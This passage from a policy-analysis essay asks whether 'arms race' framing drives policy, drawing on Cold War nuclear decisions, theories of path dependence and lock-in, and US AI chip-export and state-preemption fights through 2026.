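The two sides may still have reacted to each other. The Soviets had about 200 ICBMs in 1964–65 and 570 by mid-1967, and then passed the American total. This growth followed the American build-up of the early 1960s and may have been partly a response to it. American forecasts could have been too low because officials underestimated how strongly the Soviets would react to Minuteman, which would still make this an arms race of action and reaction. Testing this would require Soviet records of why the leadership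 approved the missiles.

Wohlstetter also reported that American spending on strategic weapons was high from 1956 to 1961 and then fell steeply. This is evidence against the idea that an arms race drives spending up without end. But the years of high spending coincided with the missile gap and an earlier false alarm about Soviet bombers, so fear of falling behind may have helped cause it. Spending also tends to fall once a government has bought its missiles and only has to maintain them.

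The evidence from missile numbers is similarly mixed. The United States kept its Minuteman force at 1,000 even when the Soviets passed that number, which would not be expected in a simple spiral. But from 1970 it replaced many of these missiles with a version that carried three warheads, so the competition continued in a form that missile counts and budgets do not capture.

### Three cases of restraint

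The superpowers also limited some of their weapons during the arms race, and the United States gave up one kind on its own.

| Decision | What the United States gave up | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Test underground |
| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | The use and stockpiling of biological weapons | Do defensive research and retaliate with nuclear weapons |
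| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | A missile defence of the whole country | Defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and put more warheads on its missiles |

Kennedy signed the test ban less than three years after campaigning on the missile gap. Richard Nixon, who approved the other two decisions, had built his early career on opposition to communism. Both presidents were competing with the Soviet Union and said so. An acknowledged arms race was therefore not enough to make the United States build or test every weapon it could.

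It is less clear whether these presidents used the race framing in the strict sense, as a contest that one side must win. In a June 1963 speech, a few weeks before the test ban, Kennedy said that both countries were caught in a dangerous cycle in which new weapons led to counterweapons. He was still describing an arms race, but as a shared danger. The commissioners who warned Truman in 1949 about intensifying the race had used the idea in the same way. Public attitudes had also changed, because the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war in October 1962. Both the framing and the circumstances therefore differed between 1950 and 1963, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

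The framing may also have limited what Kennedy could achieve. He had wanted a ban on all tests, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect underground tests. To win support for the partial ban, he promised the military and the Senate a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the United States then carried out hundreds of these tests. Either distrust of the Soviets or the military's wish to keep developing weapons would explain this result without any talk of winning a race.

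The ABM Treaty had a different basis. Neither side had a defence that could stop a large attack, and each had reason to fear that the other would answer a defence with more missiles. Opposition in the United States was strong enough that the Senate split 50–50 in August 1969 on a proposal to block an American system, which survived only on the vice president's vote. Each government could also use satellites to look for the large radars that a national defence would need, so it could expect to find out if the other cheated. The treaty thus met the conditions under which restraint is most likely in an assurance game.

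The biological weapons decision did not depend on any such confidence, and Nixon announced it without waiting for a Soviet promise. Both countries later signed a treaty banning the weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Nixon's advisers had concluded that germs were unreliable on the battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that further American work might help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If a weapon adds nothing to a country's security, the country does better without it whether or not its rival holds back. Race rhetoric has little influence in such a case, because an official can admit that the rival may go ahead and still recommend stopping.

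Critics of the race framing can cite these cases as evidence that a race leaves governments some choice, but the cases are much weaker evidence that a government will give up a weapon it considers decisive. Each president kept a substitute, and in 1972 both sides could still shift the competition to offensive warheads. People also remember treaties more readily than failed proposals for restraint, such as the one Truman rejected.

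That proposal and Nixon's decision rested on almost the same argument. Oppenheimer's committee said the United States did not need the hydrogen bomb because it could retaliate with fission bombs, and Nixon's advisers said it did not need biological weapons because it could retaliate with nuclear ones. Truman's defense secretary and Joint Chiefs wanted the hydrogen bomb, whereas Nixon's defense secretary favoured ending the biological programme. Officials' beliefs about what each weapon could do, and who in the government wanted it, help to explain why the argument failed in 1950 and succeeded in 1969. The arms race does not help to explain the difference, because the country was in one both times.

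## How decisions persist after their reasons have gone

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, ending a programme that dated from the Second World War and had its own laboratories and stockpiles. The Minuteman force, by contrast, kept growing after 1961, although officials knew by then that there was no missile gap. People who blame the race framing for a policy often confuse what caused the decision with how hard it is to undo.

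How long a decision lasts does not show whether the framing caused it, since the next government can quickly reverse a decision the framing caused, and a decision with other causes can become almost permanent. If a weapons programme outlives the fear that started it, people may conclude that the fear was only an excuse, when the programme had become too expensive to stop. If a policy is very hard to repeal, they may blame the framing for all of the policy's effects, even though the government would have adopted it a few years later anyway.

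A decision is locked in when it has become so hard to reverse that it persists even if its original reasons disappear. Most explanations of lock-in come from economists who studied competing technologies.

### Why early steps matter more

Scholars often use "path dependence" for any case in which earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers Margaret Levi's narrower definition, in which a country has started down a track and "the costs of reversal are very high". He attributes these costs to increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next more attractive compared with the alternatives.

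Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises to 2/3. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, twice the chance of three heads from a fair coin. The share of red balls eventually settles, but any final share is equally likely. The first draw moves the share by 17 percentage points, while a draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by less than one.

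The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology, and Pierson finds the same conditions in politics. A system for licensing chip exports could meet all of them:

- Set-up costs: once the government has an office and a database, each extra licence is cheap to process, while a different system would need new ones.
- Learning: officials and exporters get better at using the rules they have.
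- Coordination: the system works better if allies adopt matching rules, and it is then awkward for any one country to change.
- Expectations: companies that expect the rules to last invest accordingly, which gives them a reason to oppose repeal.

According to *Path Dependence*, the need for coordination between railways was so strong that new lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another.

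Economists call money already spent a sunk cost and advise ignoring it when deciding whether to continue. Pierson thinks the term is misleading here, because an old investment may still be producing benefits that a replacement could match only after a new investment. Suppose a government has spent $10 billion on a system that costs $1 billion a year to run. Another system would do the same job for $0.6 billion a year but would cost $6 billion to build. The $10 billion is irrelevant, but switching would still take 15 years to pay for itself. A government starting from nothing would choose the other system, because it costs less both to build and to run.

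Organisations, like machinery, can keep a decision in place after its reasons have gone. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likens the information channels and codes an organisation needs to durable capital assets. An export office's forms and expertise lose much of their value if the rules are abolished, and its staff also have jobs to protect. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled about 1 percent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. But Skocpol chose associations that had become large, so these figures probably overstate how long a typical organisation lasts.

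Pierson argues that reversal is especially hard in politics. Politicians face the drawbacks of a change now, while the benefits may arrive after they have left office. Those who design a policy may also deliberately make it hard to repeal, to protect it from their opponents. Governments do have one advantage over markets in that they can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. Pierson regards this as a fairly easy case, because the main problem was coordination and the other burdens of switching were small.

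### Showing that another path was open

Arthur imagined an island where drivers settle on one side of the road through small chance events, such as a dog running into the street. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, reply that powerful people often make such choices. Paris, for example, introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe.

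Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome". The period has to be short compared with the process it starts. A researcher also has to say which outcome it was critical for, because a year that transforms a country's party system may leave its army unchanged.

A critical juncture can end without change, because leaders may seriously consider a new policy and still keep the old one. A dramatic change also isn't enough to prove that there was a juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to use process tracing to establish which options were available and viable to the people who made the decision. For an AI policy, that might mean finding a drafted alternative, an official with the authority to adopt it, and enough votes or money to carry it out.

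In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, the economic historian Paul David (1999) says the paths must also be stable, so that people who took different ones would not soon have ended up in the same place. He also requires that nobody chose the path mainly for the consequences that interest us now.

Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb passes the availability test, since some people inside his government supported restraint. It does less well on the stability test. York's account suggests that the United States would have built the weapon a few years later anyway. If so, the decision affected when the country got the bomb but was not a critical juncture for whether it got one.

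### Was the path worth leaving?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists find lock-in far too easily. They use the competition between VHS and Beta, two incompatible formats for home video, to separate three claims:

- The formats were equally good, and VHS won by chance. Leaving VHS would be costly, but nobody lost anything from the choice.
- Beta was better, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret the choice, but it was not a mistake given what they knew.
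- People knew, or know now, that Beta was better and that the gain from choosing it would exceed the cost, but they stayed with VHS.

Only the last claim describes an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare. Staying is an error only if switching would gain more than it costs, and in that case somebody can usually profit by arranging the switch.

The best-known dispute concerns the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 David described it as much worse than August Dvorak's layout, and repeated a claim that typists who retrained recovered the cost within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the evidence highly problematic. Another economist, Deirdre McCloskey, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched.

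David called this reasoning circular because it rules out market failure by assuming that markets would correct any failure. He also asked why only one side should have to prove how large the losses were. He is right that the survival of QWERTY doesn't prove it was efficient. But McCloskey's question is a fair test of the ten-day claim, because a company that large could have retrained its own staff and benefited without coordinating with other employers.

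Pierson points out that the objection is weaker in politics because nobody can buy a badly designed agency and keep the profit from improving it. Suppose repealing a policy costs 6 units now and saves 1 unit a year for 20 years. The country gains 14 units overall, but a politician who looks only two years ahead sees a cost of 6 and a gain of 2. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked into inferior outcomes, but acknowledged that less is known about other settings.

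Their objection remains a useful check on claims about AI policy. A policy may survive because it is still useful or because nobody has tried to repeal it. It is locked in only if it stays in place because it is hard to reverse.

### The bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* reports that Germany's leaders decided against a crash effort, which they expected to take three to four years, in June 1942, around the time the Americans moved towards production. The article concludes that the American scientists were still right to press ahead, given how little they knew. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice was regrettable in hindsight but not an avoidable error.

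The fear of a German bomb faded gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that conclusion. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was using the past tense when he told members of Congress about the race with Germany. In November the Alsos mission, an Allied team that searched captured territory for evidence of German atomic research, found documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, and noted that they turned up eight months before the first American test (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). He was less certain at the time, and full confirmation came only in the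 spring of 1945, when the government could still have stopped before the test.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was apparently the only scientist who left because the German threat had gone. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave when it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Colleagues who shared his concerns gave him their reasons for staying, most often scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

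The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, and the official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Some colleagues might have left too if they had known he thought the project had lost its purpose. If so, secrecy helped keep the project staffed by preventing people from learning each other's views.

Momentum is one explanation for why the bomb project continued. Curiosity and careers help explain why the scientists stayed, but not why the government kept paying them. For the government, it mattered more that most of the plants already existed, so a reason too weak to justify starting the project could still have justified finishing it. For example, if the bomb cost 2 units in total and the government had already spent 1.5, a purpose worth 1 unit would not have justified the full cost, but it would have justified spending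 the last 0.5.

The war with Japan was one such reason. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target was Japan rather than Germany, so officials had considered Japan as a target long before Strasbourg. The war explains why work continued until August 1945, when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, but not why the country kept making them after Japan surrendered.

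Competition with the Soviet Union could explain that. Rotblat recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If he remembered correctly, Groves, who headed the project, had another reason to continue it months before the German threat disappeared. But Rotblat was writing about 40 years later, did not vouch for the exact words, and was reporting one general's view. Wanting an advantage over the Soviets is also different from fearing that they would get the bomb first. Before the Soviet test of 1949, according to Houghton, the consensus in Washington put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953. Officials who believed this had little reason to think they were in a close race.

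The war with Japan, together with how little more it took to finish the bomb, best explains why work continued in the last months of the war. Rivalry with the Soviets probably mattered more afterwards, when the United States also had laboratories and plants built to make bombs. There is little sign of lock-in before August 1945, because nobody with the power to cancel the project seems to have wanted to. Minutes showing that officials wanted to stop but decided they had already spent too much would change that judgement. Fear of Germany may therefore have been necessary to start a project of this size in 1942, even though it was no longer necessary to keep the project going by 1945.

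### Counting the years a decision adds

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates how long something lasts from how much of that duration an event caused. For a feature of the world, such as a policy, and an event that affects it, T is how long the feature lasts given the event. V is the total value the feature contributes, which is negative if the feature is harmful. ΔT and ΔV are how much the event changes T and V, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

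significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the value the event added. In the paper's example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event, it would have been present only in the middle two, so the event adds the first and last. Persistence is 4 periods and contingency is 2/4. The two added periods contribute 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is 9/2 and the product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9.

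Suppose the race framing leads a government to adopt a policy in 2025 that lasts until 2055. Without the framing, the government would have adopted it in 2030, and it would still have ended in 2055. The policy lasts 30 years, but the framing added five of them, so contingency is 5/30, or 1/6. If the policy does 2 units of harm a year, the framing is responsible for 10 of the 60 units.

Lock-in can make the policy last longer without increasing the number of years for which the framing is responsible. If the policy instead ended in 2085 with or without the framing, persistence would double to 60 years and contingency would fall to 1/12, but the framing would still have added five years. The framing would be responsible for all 60 years only if the government would never have adopted the policy without it.

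The hydrogen bomb is an extreme case. The United States first tested one in 1952, about 74 years ago. If refusing to develop it in 1950 would have delayed it by three years, its contingency so far is about 3/74, or 4 percent. Those three years could still have mattered more than most, which would count toward significance.

The result depends on the end date. If the policy would have lasted 30 years whenever it began, starting in 2030 would mean ending in 2060. ΔT and contingency would then be zero, and significance would be undefined because its formula divides by zero. But the timing could matter. If the policy does 4 units of harm a year before 2030 and 2 units a year afterwards, it does 70 units in total if it starts in 2025 and 60 if it starts in 2030. An alternative version of the framework handles this case by defining contingency as ΔV/V, which gives 10/70, or 1/7.

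When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues suggest using expected durations. Suppose the framing raises the probability of a 30-year policy from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected duration rises from 12 years to 18, and the framing accounts for 6 of those 18 years, so contingency is 1/3. Pearl's formula for the probability of necessity gives the same figure, because the framing changes only whether the policy happens, not how long it lasts. If the policy would have lasted only 15 years without the framing, the expected duration would rise from 6 years to 18, and contingency would be 2/3.

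### Signs of lock-in in AI policy

The framework needs an estimate of how long a policy will last. Four kinds of evidence can help with that for AI policy.

Repealing a policy can take votes as well as money. A president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI, but repealing a federal law takes a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate. To judge whether a policy is locked in, one has to compare the difficulty of repeal with what repeal would achieve. A policy that is easy to repeal may survive because repeal would bring no benefit, and in that case it isn't locked in.

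The number of bodies that depend on a policy is easy to count but can mislead, because some have much more reason to defend it than others. An agency that could move its staff to other work has little reason to defend the policy, while a small contractor with no other customer may fight hard for it. Some of the companies most affected by a rule also want it gone, as Nvidia did with the chip controls. It is more useful to compare what some bodies would lose from repeal with what others would gain, weighted by their influence.

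Contracts and infrastructure bind a government to a policy only to the extent that they would lose value if the policy changed. A contract that either side can end cheaply does little to bind them. If a data centre costs $10 billion and would be worth $9 billion without the policy that encouraged it, only $1 billion depends on the policy. The data centre may keep the country committed to large-scale computing, but it would be just as useful under stricter safety rules.

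A rule can also be easier to reverse than its effects. The US government could lift a chip control in a day, but that would not close the Chinese factories that opened because of it. Researchers measuring lock-in should therefore record separately whether the government can repeal the rule and whether repeal would restore the earlier situation.

Reversals are the most direct evidence, because a policy that a government repeals without much difficulty was not locked in. The absence of a repeal is weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody tried. Researchers should therefore also record failed attempts, who supported them, and whether they failed because of cost. They also need to check whether a government that repealed a rule soon brought it back under another name.

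It may be especially hard to tell when the original reason for an AI policy has gone. Satellite photographs ended the argument about the missile gap, but software is harder to verify. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a country can fake progress in AI relatively easily and lead others to chase capabilities that may not exist. A policy might then outlast the threat because nobody can show that the threat has passed. That would look like lock-in from outside, but better intelligence could end the policy quickly.

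The race framing may be harder to reverse than the policies it supports. Pierson argues that people's basic understandings of politics are also path dependent, because people notice information that fits what they already believe, filter out the rest, and share their views with colleagues who do the same. If the framing persists, officials could repeal one rule after another and justify each repeal as a better way to win the race.

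## United States AI policy under one race framing

Since 2022, under two administrations, the US government has tightened controls on chip exports, loosened them and begun to tighten them again. It has also imposed reporting requirements on AI developers and then removed them. Politicians defended nearly all of these steps as ways to stay ahead of China.

The "same framing, different decision" comparison fits the United States policy record best of the four comparisons for testing causal claims, though a constant framing may still explain what successive policies have in common.

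Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* collects examples of the framing from a single year. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited an "AI arms race with China" to support a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, used the race to argue for more coal power, Mast used it to argue for tracking the location of exported chips, and Meeks used it to argue against the administration's chip sales. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained at a hearing that everyone kept repeating the phrase and asked what strategies the country had.

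### Chip exports in both directions

The table lists the main decisions and proposals, with the reason supporters gave for each. It starts with the Biden administration's October 2022 controls, which also covered equipment for making advanced chips.

| Decision or proposal | How it was supposed to keep America ahead |
|---|---|
| October 2022 controls (Biden) | Deny China the chips it needs to catch up |
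| January 2025 "diffusion rule" (Biden), which limited chip sales to most countries | Stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and keep the largest AI systems in the US and allied states |
| Withdrawal of that rule, May 2025 (Trump) | Spare American companies a heavy burden and let the world build on American chips |
| Permission to sell H200 chips to China, December 2025 (Trump) | Keep Chinese customers on American technology and deny Huawei their business |
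| Bills against such sales, 2025–26 (both parties) | Deny China the chips it needs to catch up |

The 2022 controls are the best evidence that the framing affected a chip decision. The Commerce Department publicly justified them by citing China's military uses of the chips and its human rights abuses, and a government worried only about those might have restricted the same chips. But three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and now needed "as large of a lead as possible". The controls fit this new aim. A government content with a two-generation lead would have let the performance limits rise as chips improved, but these limits were fixed, so the gap between what Americans and Chinese could buy would widen.

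Trump's decision on the H200 is harder to trace to the race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that export limits only helped Huawei and other Chinese firms, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025), and the White House made much the same case. Yet it demanded 25 percent of the revenue from the sales. That charge either raises the price of Nvidia's chips in China or makes selling them less profitable, and neither helps keep customers away from Huawei. The volumes also fit the argument poorly. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. That left about three-quarters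 of the requested volume for other suppliers, although officials may have wanted to balance the market against security.

Trade bargaining explains the charge better. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told reporters in July 2025 that an earlier decision to resume sales of a weaker Nvidia chip was part of the administration's trade deal with China over magnets. A month later Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips. Meeks accuses the administration of using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks. Lobbying may also explain the decision, since Huang had pressed Trump for months. Either could have produced the decision without any theory about Huawei, in which case the race framing was an excuse. But the chips were useful in a negotiation only because Washington had restricted them, and the race framing probably contributed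 to those restrictions in 2022.

Whichever motive prevailed, the two administrations differed less than the table suggests. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, out of China. The administrations disagreed on how old a chip had to be before China could buy it, but neither proposed selling China the best ones. A shared framing could explain this limit, but so could the chips' military value.

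### The same bills, a year later

The bills against chip sales help test whether the race framing drives policy, because their prospects changed while the argument for them hardly did. Late in 2025 Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers first. The act had bipartisan support, but Nvidia opposed it, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill, Roll Call reported. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the proposal, later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

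In January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's export bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved almost unanimously. He endorsed a post claiming that the bill would make it harder for Trump to position the country against China. Sacks and Mast both invoked the AI race in their arguments, and Sacks's side kept the bill from becoming law for most of the year.

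In late October, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips into China. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Huang testified to Congress on 1 December that he had never believed the former executive was a spy and that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but he conceded that some chips had been diverted to China (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

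Two days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the new defence package. The AI Overwatch Act, which grew out of Banks's latest effort, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict chip-making equipment (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for more than half a century. In November the administration had itself tightened one rule, to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits were needed. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

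The race framing was present in both years, so it can't explain why the restrictions failed in 2025 but came close to passing in 2026. Owen Tedford, an analyst cited in Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, attributes the new momentum to the scandal. The midterm elections may also have mattered, since Democrats won both chambers in November, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before they lost control in January.

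The framing could still have been necessary, even if a new scandal was also needed. The scandal involved a Chinese agent, and it damaged the case for chip sales because Congress already saw the chips as a prize in a contest with China. Without that belief, the same revelations might have led to an ordinary smuggling investigation.

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

Domestic policy also changed direction under the same framing. Chuck Schumer and Biden both treated regulation as part of leading in AI. In June 2023, Schumer launched a plan for American AI rules by warning that the Chinese Communist Party might set the rules instead. Biden, whose 2023 order had imposed reporting duties on AI developers, warned in his January 2025 farewell address of new threats from AI without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, had to lead its development.

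Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The White House called its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. But the Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and that passage did not mention China. Because the party had made this commitment for ideological reasons, it would probably have revoked the order with or without the race framing. The revocation is therefore one of the clearer cases of the framing being used as an excuse, although some of the platform's drafters may have had China in mind when they wrote about innovation.

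The Action Plan of July 2025 shows that the race framing settles little about policy, even within one administration. The plan says the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", but it also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. It promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries and calls for denying advanced computing power to adversaries. It therefore supported both selling and withholding American technology five months before the same administration allowed the H200 sales.

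### A moratorium that lost by 99 to 1

The attempt to stop states from regulating AI is the most direct test of whether warnings about China can get a measure through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

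The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. The House vote is an equally poor measure of support, because members were voting on a huge tax and spending bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the provision was in it. Still, the moratorium's sponsors could not hold a Senate majority, even with Republicans in control, the technology industry's support and heavy use of the China argument.

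Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was instrumental in defeating the moratorium, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). She had negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it left children and musicians unprotected. Unlike in the chip dispute, where one version of the race argument defeated another, here the race argument lost to concerns unrelated to beating China.

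The White House and its allies kept trying, with the results in this table.

| Attempt to override state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Provision for the annual defence bill, late 2025 | Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | A set of recommendations to Congress |
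| Proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, July 2026 | Put out for comment |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Under revision in the House |

In Executive Order 14365, Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's list of offending laws had stalled. In its March framework, the administration said states should not be permitted to regulate AI development but could keep general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks defended the framework as a way to protect "America's lead in the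 AI race".

PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that month that Republican leaders hoped to attach the measure to a package of child safety bills. They were now trying to win votes with something other than competition with China. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

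The resulting FRONTIER Act would override state rules only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the midterms, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The bill might therefore guarantee a minimum level of regulation, although the campaign that produced it began with a ban on state regulation. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

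States meanwhile kept legislating. They introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry analysis cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican-governed Texas has banned developing AI that encourages self-harm. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto, and Illinois adopted safety audits.

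Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act in May with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The federal campaign may have contributed, but some retreat was likely anyway, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act and the state had already postponed it.

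Party affiliation only partly explains this record. Democrats mostly opposed preemption and the White House favoured it, but Blackburn and the Texas legislators are Republicans. So is Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who has proposed a safety bill. He thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks and leave fraud and children's safety to the states, and he objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State politicians of both parties want to keep their powers, so opponents of the moratorium could tell conservative voters that states should decide for themselves, which was easier to defend than accepting that China might win.

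### "Attach the word China"

Invoking China does not always get a measure through Congress, though Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done. Within six months, Congress dropped the moratorium, the later defence bill provision and the Gain AI Act, even though supporters of all three had made the argument about China.

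A weaker version of the claim, that a China argument makes a bill more likely to pass, could still be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of technology bills become law without a China argument and 6 percent with one. Counterexamples would be easy to find, because 94 of every 100 bills that mention China would fail. But if the two groups of bills are otherwise comparable and the argument never causes a bill to fail, two-thirds of the bills that passed with it would have failed without it. To test this version, researchers would need to follow a large set of comparable bills, including those that got little attention, and record when their sponsors began to mention China. If sponsors add the argument because a bill is already in trouble, its effect will look smaller than it is.

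Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts in the Roll Call article that the competition is real. But he says people use the race narrative "to unlock" other policies, such as preemption and faster construction, that need to be evaluated on their own merits. The moratorium suggests that the race argument works less well when a proposal would take something away from elected officials who answer to their own voters.

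### Does the framing block regulation?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest case that the race framing drives policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he describes a belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce. The belief rests on three premises: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that safety rules greatly slow developers, and that racing ahead will make the country safer overall. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

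Abiri argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because a choice among several reasonable policies becomes a question of survival. As evidence, he quotes advice that OpenAI and Google gave the White House in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The administration later pursued much of this advice.

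The Senate resisted the argument within four months. Abiri acknowledges in a footnote that the moratorium failed, but treats the attempt as a high point of the paradigm. Its failure is also the best evidence that the paradigm can be resisted. His account of China raises a similar problem. He writes that Chinese leaders present AI as a contest for national survival, and in 2023 they dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. But they kept compulsory security assessments, algorithm filings and strict rules on content. A government that badly wants a rule, as Beijing wants control over speech, can impose it during a race.

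Congress often fails to regulate technology even when nobody is talking about China, so its failure so far to pass a general law on frontier AI safety, which Abiri could cite, needs no special explanation. In July 2024, for example, the Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3, but it died in the House, where the main objections concerned free speech and the burden on companies.

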